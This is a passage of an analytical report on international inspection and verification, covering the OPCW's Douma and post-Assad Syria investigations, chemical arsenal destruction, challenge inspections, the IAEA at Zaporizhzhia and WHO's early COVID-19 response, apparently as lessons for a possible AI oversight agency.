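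Henderson raised reasonable questions about the engineering, but several specialists working separately reached the opposite conclusion. The Fact-Finding Mission had also considered whether an explosion made the hole in the terrace, and rejected the idea because the pattern of fragments that a shell leaves was missing. But the OPCW never published a point-by-point reply to Henderson or the full calculations of its own unnamed experts. It said it left out his document because it dealt with attribution and belonged with the later team. That was a poor reason, since the mission's own report used engineers to answer the same question.

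The toxicologists' doubts received the least satisfactory answer. The final report of 2019 said that the symptoms could not be tied to a particular chemical, and it left out the June 2018 consultation. The 2023 team's explanation was that chlorine, which is heavier than air, would have entered through the roof, sunk through the block and reached concentrations high enough to kill within minutes. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it without examinations of the bodies.

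It is harder to argue that the attack was staged, because that requires explaining how 43 people died, and how rebels under bombardment got heavy cylinders onto two buildings and produced chemical traces and damage that convinced several laboratories and engineers. No critic has fully explained this. The argument that a government on the verge of victory had no reason to use gas is also weak, because the rebels gave up the day after the attack.

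In April 2018 Russia brought medical workers and other residents of Douma to The Hague, where they denied that there had been a chemical attack. In January 2025, after Assad's fall, three medics who had treated victims told the news agency AFP that the Syrian authorities had coerced them into false testimony. Their new accounts followed a change of government, so they are not free of pressure either, but they fit the physical evidence better.

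The central finding on Douma is therefore well supported, and the OPCW's handling of dissent did more damage than the dissent. The OPCW dismissed the objections of two experienced inspectors by questioning their roles, which invited the suspicion that it could not answer their arguments. In October 2020 Western governments made matters worse by blocking José Bustani from speaking to the Security Council in support of the dissenters. The United States had forced Bustani out as head of the OPCW in 2002. In 2021 several former OPCW officials asked for a meeting where all the inspectors involved could discuss the evidence, but the OPCW did not hold one.

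The OPCW's loss of trust is harder to measure. Russia had rejected its findings before the leaks and used the leaks afterwards, arranging for Henderson to address an informal Security Council meeting by video in January 2020. Governments in general showed little sign of losing trust. In 2018, 82 voted to give the OPCW the power to name attackers, and in 2021, after all the main leaks, 87 voted to suspend Syria. The loss was probably greater among journalists and the public, who had no intelligence services of their own and had to take the agency's word.

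### After Assad

Two months after Assad's fall in December 2024, Arias flew to Damascus for talks with the new government, and the OPCW drew up a plan that began with an inventory of sites, munitions, documents and people, according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025). Inspectors started visiting suspected sites in March 2025.

The hidden programme may have been much wider than the declared one. In its May 2026 report, the OPCW said that more than 100 locations might have been involved, in addition to the 26 Syria had declared. Its inspectors had visited over 20 locations, and Syria apparently should have declared at least four of them. At one burial site, samples from rotting barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

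A cooperative government could still lose evidence. In August 2025 former weapons experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. Partly for security reasons, inspectors did not get there until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders had gone. According to the OPCW, officials travelling with the inspectors said they did not know where the cylinders were, but other officials then said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard inspectors saw pieces that may have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

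The inspectors also had to leave Syria on 17 March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and their next visit to suspected sites began in early May. Israel had already bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from extremists. Syria's UN ambassador, Ibrahim Olabi, complained in September that repeated Israeli attacks had at times halted the search, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026).

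On the May visit, inspectors made the first large find, discovering dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reported for Syria's state news agency that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and that the rockets matched those from Ghouta. Olabi said the government had by then arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

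The find confirms that Syria's declaration was false, as the OPCW's assessment team had said since 2014. It also fits the Investigation and Identification Team's attribution of the Ltamenah attacks, which relied partly on identifying the type of bomb from fragments. None of the weapons reported so far bears directly on Douma, where the attackers used ordinary gas cylinders.

Russia was not persuaded, and told the Security Council in September that armed groups had held much of Syria at various times, that ISIS had used chemical agents, and that the secretariat had prolonged the case for more than ten years to put pressure on Assad. The OPCW did find that ISIS had used mustard agent, but a group without aircraft has little use for aerial bombs. The secretariat's persistence also looks more justified now that inspectors have found what it was asking about.

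In June 2026 Syria added to its declaration a production facility, a chemical for making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. The conference had originally required Syria to complete everything the Council demanded in 2020 first, and in May the OPCW reported that Syria had still completed none of it. In November 2025, however, the members had let the Council decide on the basis of progress instead. That was a political judgement about a new government, and Russia and the United States both supported it.

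In August inspectors watched Syria destroy 42 aerial bombs. It was the first destruction of chemical munitions in Syria that the OPCW had verified since 2014. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) notes that the bombs belonged to the category for unfilled munitions and related equipment. Destroying them removed a means of delivering poison, but the chemical agents that most worry the OPCW are still missing. Syria was also holding 18 people suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons programme and preparing the first court hearing.

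The search was continuing in November. Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that early that month inspectors had found what they believed was equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). A Syrian minister announced that a first chemical missile had been destroyed under OPCW verification (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

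Inspectors still need to visit most of the suspected sites, and all 19 outstanding issues were unresolved in September. They also have to work through the documents and establish where any remaining nerve agent went. Some of the evidence may have been destroyed in air strikes, scrapped or lost in the war. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told the magazine Arms Control Today that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration would ever be possible.

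## What happens when the inspected state is a great power

Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria were all much weaker than the governments pressing them to admit inspectors. An agency for AI would instead have to inspect the United States and China, which have the leading developers and can each veto Security Council resolutions. There is little record of inspecting such powerful states, especially China. It includes one large success, in which inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy chemical weapons that both had already agreed to give up.

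### Nuclear inspection by invitation

The NPT does not oblige its five recognised nuclear-armed members to accept any inspections. All five have volunteered for some, under agreements that took effect between 1978 and 1989. These voluntary inspections grew out of complaints in the 1960s from West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries, whose companies feared that inspectors would raise their costs and leak their secrets while American and British competitors faced neither problem. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American nuclear plants to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance.

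Under a voluntary-offer agreement, the government lists facilities that the agency may inspect, and the agency picks some of them. The United States and Britain listed most of their civilian plants, while France, Russia and China offered fewer. All five leave out their weapons programmes, and each can take material or a whole facility off the list. For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that material at "selected facilities" stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as the agreements allow (reproduced in Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*).

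The American list has included more than 200 facilities, but for years at a time inspectors have visited only a handful, including a store of surplus plutonium in South Carolina. Across all five countries, they usually visit around a dozen. The agency sensibly spends its inspectors' time elsewhere, because a government with hundreds of warheads has little motive to divert fuel from its own power stations. But as a result, the IAEA has almost no experience of inspecting anything a great power wants to hide.

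From 1996 to 2002, the IAEA worked with the United States and Russia on a way to verify plutonium from dismantled warheads without revealing the warheads' design. Engineers built instruments that measured the plutonium inside a closed container and showed inspectors only a pass or fail light. The equipment worked in demonstrations, but the two governments never put the scheme into effect.

### The destruction of the chemical arsenals

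The Chemical Weapons Convention has no exemption for great powers, and inspectors achieved much more under it. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, about 94% of which belonged to Russia and the United States.

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stockpile | 39,967 tonnes | 27,770 tonnes |
| Share destroyed by the end of 2011 | 60% | 90% |
| Final treaty deadline | 29 April 2012 | 29 April 2012 |
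| Destruction completed | 27 September 2017 | 7 July 2023 |

OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running, monitored the process with their own recording equipment and checked the paperwork. Even in 2023, when only three American plants were still running, this took 2,572 inspector-days, more than that year's 196 inspections of chemical industry sites required, according to OPCW (2024). After the last American rocket was destroyed, the Pentagon said this was the first time an international body had verified the destruction of an entire declared category of weapons of mass destruction.

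Russia and the United States both finished destroying their chemical weapons years late. The original deadline was April 2007, and in 2006 the OPCW's members extended it by five years, the most the convention allows. Russia started during the economic collapse of the 1990s and at first relied on American and other Western aid. It eventually spent more than $5 billion, according to *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons* (Military Times, 2017). In the United States, people living near the depots fought the army's plan to burn the weapons. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) quotes a Kentucky campaigner who said the main challenge was persuading the military to neutralize them chemically instead.

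By 2011 it was clear that the United States and Russia would both miss the final deadline too. In *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011), the members told them and Libya to finish "in the shortest time possible", set their own completion dates, report regularly and let delegations visit. The members did not say that missing the deadline would break the convention. The vote was 101 to one. Iran cast the only vote against, called the American delay "a clear-cut case of non-compliance" and wanted it reported to the United Nations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, Iran's ambassador did not mention Russia, which was further behind.

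Iran had a good legal argument, since the convention set a fixed date and ruled out any further extension. But it is not obvious that the members were lenient because the offenders were powerful, since Libya got the same terms. Albania had missed its deadline in 2007, reportedly because its incinerator burned out, which *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) suggests might count as an event beyond Albania's control. The countries that missed their deadlines were all destroying their weapons in front of inspectors, and the lenient approach worked. A decision by Russia or the United States to keep some weapons would have been a much harder test.

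### Novichok and the attempted hack

On 11 October 2017 the OPCW's director-general gave Russia a certificate marking the full destruction of its 39,967 tonnes of chemical weapons. Less than five months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died in July 2018 after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin had authorised the operation. Russia denies any involvement.

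The certificate covered what Russia had declared, and Russia had never declared a Novichok programme. The convention bans any chemical intended as a weapon, but routine inspections follow lists of named chemicals, and members added Novichoks to those lists only in 2019. Better lists would probably not have prevented the attack. Although inspectors can account for thousands of tonnes in guarded depots, an assassin needs less than a gram, which any competent laboratory could hide.

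Britain asked the OPCW for technical help, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not report where it came from. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally raised it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance. In 2020 a Novichok nerve agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The following year 45 member states used the convention's clarification procedure to question Russia, which replied with questions of its own.

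Russia did eventually face consequences. In November 2023 it lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, getting 65 votes in a secret ballot, one fewer than it needed for re-election. Jakob, in *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, records that this was the first time Russia had lost its seat. The secret ballot let governments act against Russia without the open vote that suspending Syria's rights had required.

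Russia also tried to hack the OPCW itself. In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. The boot held an antenna and other equipment for breaking into the agency's wireless network. The OPCW had just confirmed the identity of the poison used in Salisbury and was sending its team to Douma. Dutch military intelligence, working with the British, caught the four on 13 April and put them on a plane to Moscow. The Dutch government made the case public in October and said the officers had also planned to travel to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that analyses samples for the OPCW. Russia said the visit was routine.

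The GRU operation failed because the host country had a capable intelligence service and a tip from an ally. An agency of a few hundred staff could not have expected to stop it alone. The United States had used its people inside UNSCOM to spy, so both of the largest nuclear powers have spied on or through weapons inspectors.

### What Congress would not allow

The United States was one of the main drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it was slow to accept inspections of its own industry. Congress passed the necessary law only in October 1998, 18 months after the convention came into force, and inspectors did not reach American commercial plants until 2000.

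The law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the convention does not give. Under the convention, a state may protect secrets through "managed access", for instance by covering equipment or limiting which rooms inspectors enter, but it may not turn inspectors away altogether. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. The Senate had already made it a condition of ratification that, if an owner objects to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

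Supporters of these limits wanted to protect trade secrets and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The warrant rule is the easiest to defend, since no treaty can override the American constitution. The ban on exporting samples does more damage, because the most persuasive evidence in North Korea and Syria came from samples that inspectors took out of the country and laboratories in several other countries analysed. No president is known to have used the power to refuse an inspection, but critics warned from the start that other governments could copy it, and that the United States would be in a poor position to object.

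### The inspection nobody has asked for

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it and needs the votes of three-quarters of its 41 members to do so, so a great power with only a few allies cannot block it. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours. But the inspected state can delay their entry, and about five days may pass between first notice and access.

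No member has ever demanded one. The OPCW still has to keep its inspectors trained and equipped for the day somebody does.

*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) gives three reasons why states may be reluctant to request a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, which has diplomatic drawbacks. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site. The accused can also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. At the time, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay, but neither accuser had requested an inspection.

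Governments also hesitate to request an inspection because it might fail. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find a "smoking gun" such as filled shells, and would more probably find a pattern of discrepancies. The accuser would then have used its political capital to get an ambiguous result. Trapp adds that governments worried that using the procedure badly in Syria would damage it. In 2013 the Executive Council had given them a stronger power there, telling the secretariat to inspect any site a member named, with no option for the Council to stop it. No government used that power either, and the OPCW's inspectors entered Syria only with the government's consent.

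Governments have not carried out a challenge inspection since 1997, despite repeated chemical attacks in Syria and a poisoning in England, so the threat of one cannot be frightening many of them. It may still deter some cheating, and that possibility is hard to disprove. Technical obstacles are not the main problem. After years of practice inspections at sensitive government sites, British officials concluded that inspectors could have some form of access to any building.

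### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in southern Ukraine, the largest in Europe, in March 2022. All six reactors are shut down, but their fuel still needs electricity for cooling. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi led a team across the front line that September, and two of its members stayed. The IAEA has kept a small rotating group living at the plant ever since, although the Russian army controls it and the Ukrainian government owns it.

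The staff check the cooling systems, backup generators and radiation levels, talk to operators and record the explosions they hear. They can go only where the occupiers let them. In July 2023 Ukraine said Russia had put explosives on the roofs of reactor buildings. The agency needed about a month to get onto two of the roofs, where it found no explosives. Russia has also kept the staff out of parts of the turbine halls for long periods. The agency publishes these refusals in its regular updates, so readers can at least tell what it has not seen.

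The IAEA does not say who fires on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In April 2024 drones struck the site and one hit the dome of a reactor building. IAEA staff confirmed the damage, Russia blamed Ukraine, and Ukraine denied it. Grossi said the agency would need indisputable evidence to name anyone. The agency was similarly cautious in late 2026. On 25 November the plant lost its last external power line, the 28th such loss of the war. Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026) says this was "reportedly due to military activity". Grossi called for "maximum military restraint from both sides".

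The case for this restraint is that it keeps the agency's staff at the plant and both armies talking to the agency. The IAEA arranged its ninth local ceasefire so that engineers could repair the power line, and external power returned after the plant had spent eleven days on diesel generators (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored*, 2026). Russia could have refused that ceasefire, or expelled the staff, if the agency had been publicly blaming it for attacks. The evidence of who carried out an attack is also poor, because the staff usually see a crater or a burnt drone some time afterwards, at a place the occupying side has chosen to show them.

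Ukraine's supporters reply that appeals to "both sides" treat Russia and Ukraine as equally responsible for a danger that exists only because Russia took the plant. Greenpeace argued in 2023 that the agency's four inspectors were too few and too restricted, and that the agency was not reporting Russian breaches of its safety principles. In 2025 Ukraine protested when a new team reached the plant through Russian-held territory, because it saw the route as a step towards accepting Russian control.

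The criticism is weaker on individual attacks than on the occupation. If the agency guessed wrong about who launched a drone, it would damage its credibility. But nobody disputes whose soldiers are inside the plant, and in September 2022 the IAEA's Board called on Russia to cease all actions there. Only Russia and China voted against, and Russian forces stayed. The OPCW dealt with a similar problem in Syria by giving fact-finding and attribution to separate teams, so that the people who needed access were not the ones assigning blame. The IAEA has no separate attribution team, and creating one would need the support of governments on its Board, where Russia has a seat but no veto.

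## The World Health Organization and COVID-19

In January 2020 WHO faced much the same choice as the IAEA at Zaporizhzhia, between speaking plainly about a powerful government and keeping the access that government allowed. It praised China in public while its staff complained in private that China was withholding data. Its later mistakes over masks and airborne spread had other causes. After WHO declared an emergency, most governments did little for weeks.

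### What WHO can and cannot demand

WHO's powers during an outbreak come from the International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties. Under the rules in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. An event qualifies if it meets two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it poses a significant risk of international spread, and it poses a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. The government must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and the number of deaths.

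WHO may use news stories, tips from scientists or information from other countries without waiting for a government to report. Before acting on this information, it must ask the government concerned to verify it, and that government has 24 hours to reply. WHO can then warn other governments in confidence. Official reports get more protection than information from these other sources. WHO generally may not pass them on until WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or met one of a few similar conditions.

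The director-general decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. The country can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it. A declaration lets the director-general issue recommendations, for example on travel, but countries do not have to follow them.

WHO has no right to enter a country, so it can only offer to help with an on-site assessment, and the government can decline. The only consequence of declining is that WHO may then tell other governments what it knows.

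### The first thirty days

WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 by three routes, none of them a notification from Beijing. *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's report on a review that WHO's members had requested, describes these routes. WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan's health authority about 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. WHO's headquarters picked up a translated Chinese news story from ProMED, an online service that circulates outbreak reports. Taiwan's disease control agency, which had also seen the news, emailed WHO to ask for more information. Taiwan later said that its email, which mentioned that patients were in isolation, had been a warning of spread between people, but the email did not say so directly.

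WHO asked China for information the next day and began the formal verification procedure on 3 January. China reported 44 cases and no deaths. On 5 January WHO alerted every government. It said there was no evidence of significant human-to-human transmission and recommended no special measures for travellers.

By then three Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's full genome, which other countries needed to design tests and confirm their own cases. The laboratories had not published it because on 3 January China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) drew on internal documents, dozens of interviews and leaked recordings of WHO's meetings that month. China's foreign ministry called the story "totally untrue", according to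 KFF's *China rejects report that it delayed COVID-19 information sharing with WHO* (2020), but it did not account for the recordings.

In the recordings, WHO officials complained that they could not judge how easily the virus spread. Maria Van Kerkhove, an epidemiologist who became WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, said they were "going on very minimal information". Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said that Chinese officials were giving WHO news "15 minutes before it appears on CCTV", the state broadcaster. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, wanted to press China harder. He pointed out that WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania the previous September for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak, and told colleagues that "we have to be consistent".

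On 11 January a team in Shanghai led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen published the genome without waiting for official approval. The government laboratories released theirs the next day, and the authorities temporarily shut Zhang's laboratory. Scientists in Thailand compared Zhang's sequence with an unidentified virus they had found in a sick traveller, and the two matched completely. Thailand's case, which WHO announced on 13 January, was the first confirmed outside China.

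WHO's public message on 14 January was confused. Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited human-to-human transmission was certainly possible. Hours later, WHO tweeted that preliminary Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of it. The same day, China's top health official told colleagues in a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, records that WHO's Western Pacific office acknowledged limited human-to-human transmission on 19 January. China confirmed it on national television the next day.

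The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decided to wait, even as China sealed off Wuhan. On 28 January he flew to Beijing to meet President Xi Jinping, and China agreed to admit an international team. Tedros called China's level of commitment "incredible". On 30 January the committee met again and recommended a declaration, and Tedros declared the emergency the same day. There were then 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

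### Whether the praise worked

The recordings suggest that WHO was short of information itself and praised China in the hope of getting more, rather than colluding with it, as Donald Trump alleged. Several experts told Associated Press that confronting China might have ended WHO's access altogether. The joint mission that toured China from 16 to 24 February does seem to have been a benefit of WHO's approach. It gave other countries an early, detailed account of the disease and of how the lockdown had slowed it.

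Events in early January suggest that disclosure by others worked better than WHO's tact. State media announced the new virus after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and the government laboratories published their genomes after Zhang had. The case in Thailand prompted Chinese officials to prepare for a pandemic. WHO had no unpublished genome to release, but it could have said publicly that it had repeatedly asked for patient data and not received it. Instead it thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately", which China had not done. The tact was probably defensible, but the false statement was not, because other governments were relying on WHO to tell them how good China's information was.

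WHO showed other countries the same tact it showed China. In November, Medical Xpress (2020) carried an investigation into WHO's private assessments of other countries, which described an agency that depends on behind-the-scenes talks.

### SARS in 2003

WHO had handled China differently in 2003, during the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), which was also caused by a new coronavirus. SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003.

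WHO's formal powers were weaker then. Phelan and Gostin (2025) explain in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* that the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. They did not authorise WHO to warn travellers away from a country because of a new disease, but it did so. It issued a global alert on 12 March, and on 2 April it advised people to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong. It added Beijing and Toronto later that month, despite Canada's furious objections.

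On 16 April a WHO team in Beijing said publicly that the city probably had 100 to 200 cases, when the official figure was 37. Four days later China raised the figure to 339, and the health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their jobs. WHO was not the only source of pressure, because a Chinese military doctor had already told journalists about hidden patients. Gro Harlem Brundtland, then WHO's director-general, said publicly that China should have let WHO help sooner.

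The timing complicates the view that WHO became less willing to confront China between 2003 and 2020. WHO openly criticized China in 2003 two months after China's first report of SARS, whereas only 30 days passed between the first signal of COVID-19 and the emergency declaration. China was also much less powerful in 2003. Brundtland had already decided not to seek a second term, while Tedros could stand again in 2022, and did. Ryan remembered SARS more as a narrow escape than as a triumph, saying that WHO "barely got out of that one with its neck intact".

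Still, WHO had more legal authority in 2020 than in 2003, which counts against the idea that it was quiet then because it lacked authority. Some of that authority came with new procedures, and the Independent Panel complained that the 2005 regulations set conditions for the director-general to meet before acting instead of freeing WHO to act at once.

SARS was also easier to stop than COVID-19. Patients became infectious only after they had symptoms, so screening and isolation could contain it, and the outbreak ended within months, after 8,096 cases and 774 deaths. People could pass on COVID-19 without feeling ill, and blunter language from WHO would not have changed that.

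### The lost month

The Independent Panel had 13 members. Tedros chose its co-chairs, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia. The members also included Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese doctor who announced on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. These ties may have softened the panel's treatment of China, but its May 2021 report did criticize WHO.

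The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. WHO based its statements on the balance of existing evidence, so while data were scarce it kept reporting that sustained human-to-human transmission was unproven. The panel argued that with a new respiratory virus, WHO should have told governments to assume such transmission until evidence showed otherwise.

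That criticism is stronger than the one about the eight days, because most governments barely reacted to the declaration of 30 January, and an earlier one would probably have changed little. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month". On 4 February, countries outside China had reported 176 cases. By 11 March, when Tedros first described the outbreak as a pandemic, the worldwide total was 118,000 cases in 114 countries. Many governments acted only then, although the word "pandemic" had no legal force and the January declaration was WHO's highest formal alert.

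According to the panel, governments failed to act because they did not understand the threat or know how to respond to it, and because waiting seemed cheaper than acting before they knew how bad the disease was. The panel compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early and comprehensively, including South Korea, Vietnam and New Zealand, did much better than those that waited. A country's wealth and its preparedness on paper were poor predictors of how well it did. The United States did poorly despite having ranked first in the world on one index of readiness for epidemics.

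WHO therefore bears some responsibility for weak messages in January, but much less for what happened in February. By the end of January, any health ministry could read that China had locked down a city of 11 million people, and that WHO's emergency committee thought countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases, isolated them and traced their contacts.

### Masks, airborne spread and travel

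WHO also gave scientific advice on masks and airborne transmission, which had little to do with China. It changed its position on both slowly, usually after many outside scientists had changed theirs.

| Subject | Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | 29 January 2020 | Healthy people do not need them in public |
| Masks | 6 April 2020 | Evidence does not support wide public use, but governments may decide for themselves |
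| Masks | 5 June 2020 | Governments should encourage them where the virus is spreading and people cannot keep apart |
| Masks | 1 December 2020 | Where the virus is spreading, people should wear them in poorly ventilated rooms even at a distance |
| Airborne spread | 28 March 2020 | COVID-19 is "NOT airborne" |
| Airborne spread | 9 July 2020 | Airborne spread is possible in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms |
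| Airborne spread | 30 April 2021 | The virus can travel further than a metre in such rooms |
| Airborne spread | 23 December 2021 | Public guidance describes ordinary transmission as "airborne" |
| Travel | 10 January 2020 | No restrictions |
| Travel | 29 February 2020 | Still advises against restrictions, but accepts that brief ones may gain time early on |
| Travel | 30 July 2020 | Governments should reopen gradually, according to risk |
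| Travel | 19 January 2022 | Governments should lift or ease bans |

WHO's early caution on masks was understandable. There were few good trials of mask-wearing by the public, and in early February Tedros was warning of four-to-six-month delays in supplies that hospitals needed. But WHO treated a lack of proof that masks helped as a reason to advise against them, even though they were cheap and unlikely to do much harm. It could have said that masks might help and that health workers should get the good ones first. Later evidence supported a modest benefit at most. In a large randomised trial in Bangladesh, villages that received free masks and encouragement to wear them had about 9% fewer symptomatic infections. Reviewers still disagree about how much masks achieve across a whole population.

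The statement on airborne spread was worse, because WHO presented an open question as a settled fact. Infection-control specialists had long taught that most respiratory viruses travel in large droplets that fall within a metre or two, and WHO's expert advisers wanted strong evidence before they would give up that view. In July 2020, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne transmission. WHO conceded the possibility three days later, but did not publish a detailed guide to ventilation until March 2021. Meanwhile, shops and schools spent money on disinfecting surfaces. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist, said when she left in 2022 that it should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier. There is no sign that any government pressed WHO to keep to its position. An agency free of political interference can still be wrong if it consults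 too narrow a group of experts.

WHO's mandate shaped its travel advice. One purpose of the International Health Regulations is to avoid "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade", partly because a country that expects a travel ban has a reason to hide an outbreak. After South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa within days.

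WHO was right about that incentive, but its early advice was too sweeping as a prediction of what would protect people. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, quarantined returning citizens and kept deaths very low until most people had vaccines. Many other countries imposed leaky bans after the virus had already arrived, and gained little. The evidence supports early, strict closures for places that can control their borders, an option WHO's January 2020 advice left out.

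### Tests, trials and vaccines

WHO did much better technical work in other areas. It published a protocol for a laboratory test on 13 January 2020, two days after Zhang released the genome, so laboratories abroad could look for the virus before most countries had a known case. Its research programme, set up after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, had already identified obstacles to sharing data and running trials in an emergency.

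In spring 2020 WHO launched the Solidarity trial, which tested four existing drugs, including hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, on more than 11,000 hospital patients in 30 countries. Doctors were already using hydroxychloroquine widely, and Trump had promoted it. The trial found that none of the four drugs clearly reduced deaths. Such findings stop hospitals from wasting money and harming patients. Britain's Recovery trial, which WHO did not run, found the first drug that saved lives, a cheap steroid called dexamethasone.

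In April 2020 WHO and its partners founded COVAX to buy vaccines for countries that could not compete for them. It aimed to obtain two billion doses by the end of 2021. By mid-March 2021 it had shipped 30 million, according to the Independent Panel, while several rich countries had ordered enough to cover their populations twice. COVAX did not deliver its billionth dose until January 2022, so it ended 2021 with less than half its target. By then, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

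COVAX had too little money early on, when manufacturers were selling their first batches. It also depended heavily on one Indian producer, and India stopped exports in spring 2021 as its own hospitals filled. WHO could not compel India or the rich countries to share doses.

By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 countries and territories. About 57% of people in the 92 poorer countries it subsidised had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the programme with WHO, estimated that COVAX doses had prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in those countries. But COVAX did not give poor countries fair access in 2021, when vaccines were scarcest and most people receiving them had no earlier immunity.

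### The search for the origin

In May 2020 WHO's members asked Tedros to help identify the virus's animal source and how it had reached people. The request did not mention a laboratory. WHO then negotiated terms with China. Chinese scientists would carry out the first studies, and foreign experts would build on that work instead of investigating independently. The final report would be joint, so the Chinese side had to agree to its conclusions.

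Seventeen foreign and 17 Chinese experts worked on the study in Wuhan from 14 January to 10 February 2021, and the foreign experts spent the first half in quarantine. They visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a leading centre for research on bat coronaviruses, for a few hours and had no power to audit its records. They requested the underlying patient data on 174 early cases, but China gave them only summaries.

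The team's report, published on 30 March, rated spread from bats through another animal as "likely to very likely" and a laboratory incident as "extremely unlikely". The second rating was stronger than the evidence allowed, because the team had heard denials from the institute's staff but could not check them. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the foreign experts, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had not wanted the report to mention a laboratory at all, and had agreed to a mention only if the report recommended no further study of that possibility.

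On the day the WHO mission's report came out, Tedros said that its assessment of a laboratory incident had not been extensive enough, that the team had struggled to get raw data, and that he was ready to send specialists. In July he proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories in Wuhan. China rejected the proposal within a week, and no second mission took place.

WHO set up a permanent group of outside scientists, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens, to continue the work. In early 2023 researchers noticed that Chinese scientists had posted genetic data from Wuhan's Huanan market to an international database. Some swabs that contained the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread it. The data disappeared from the database soon after the researchers contacted the Chinese team. Tedros said publicly that China should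 have shared the data three years earlier, a sharper rebuke than anything he said in January 2020.

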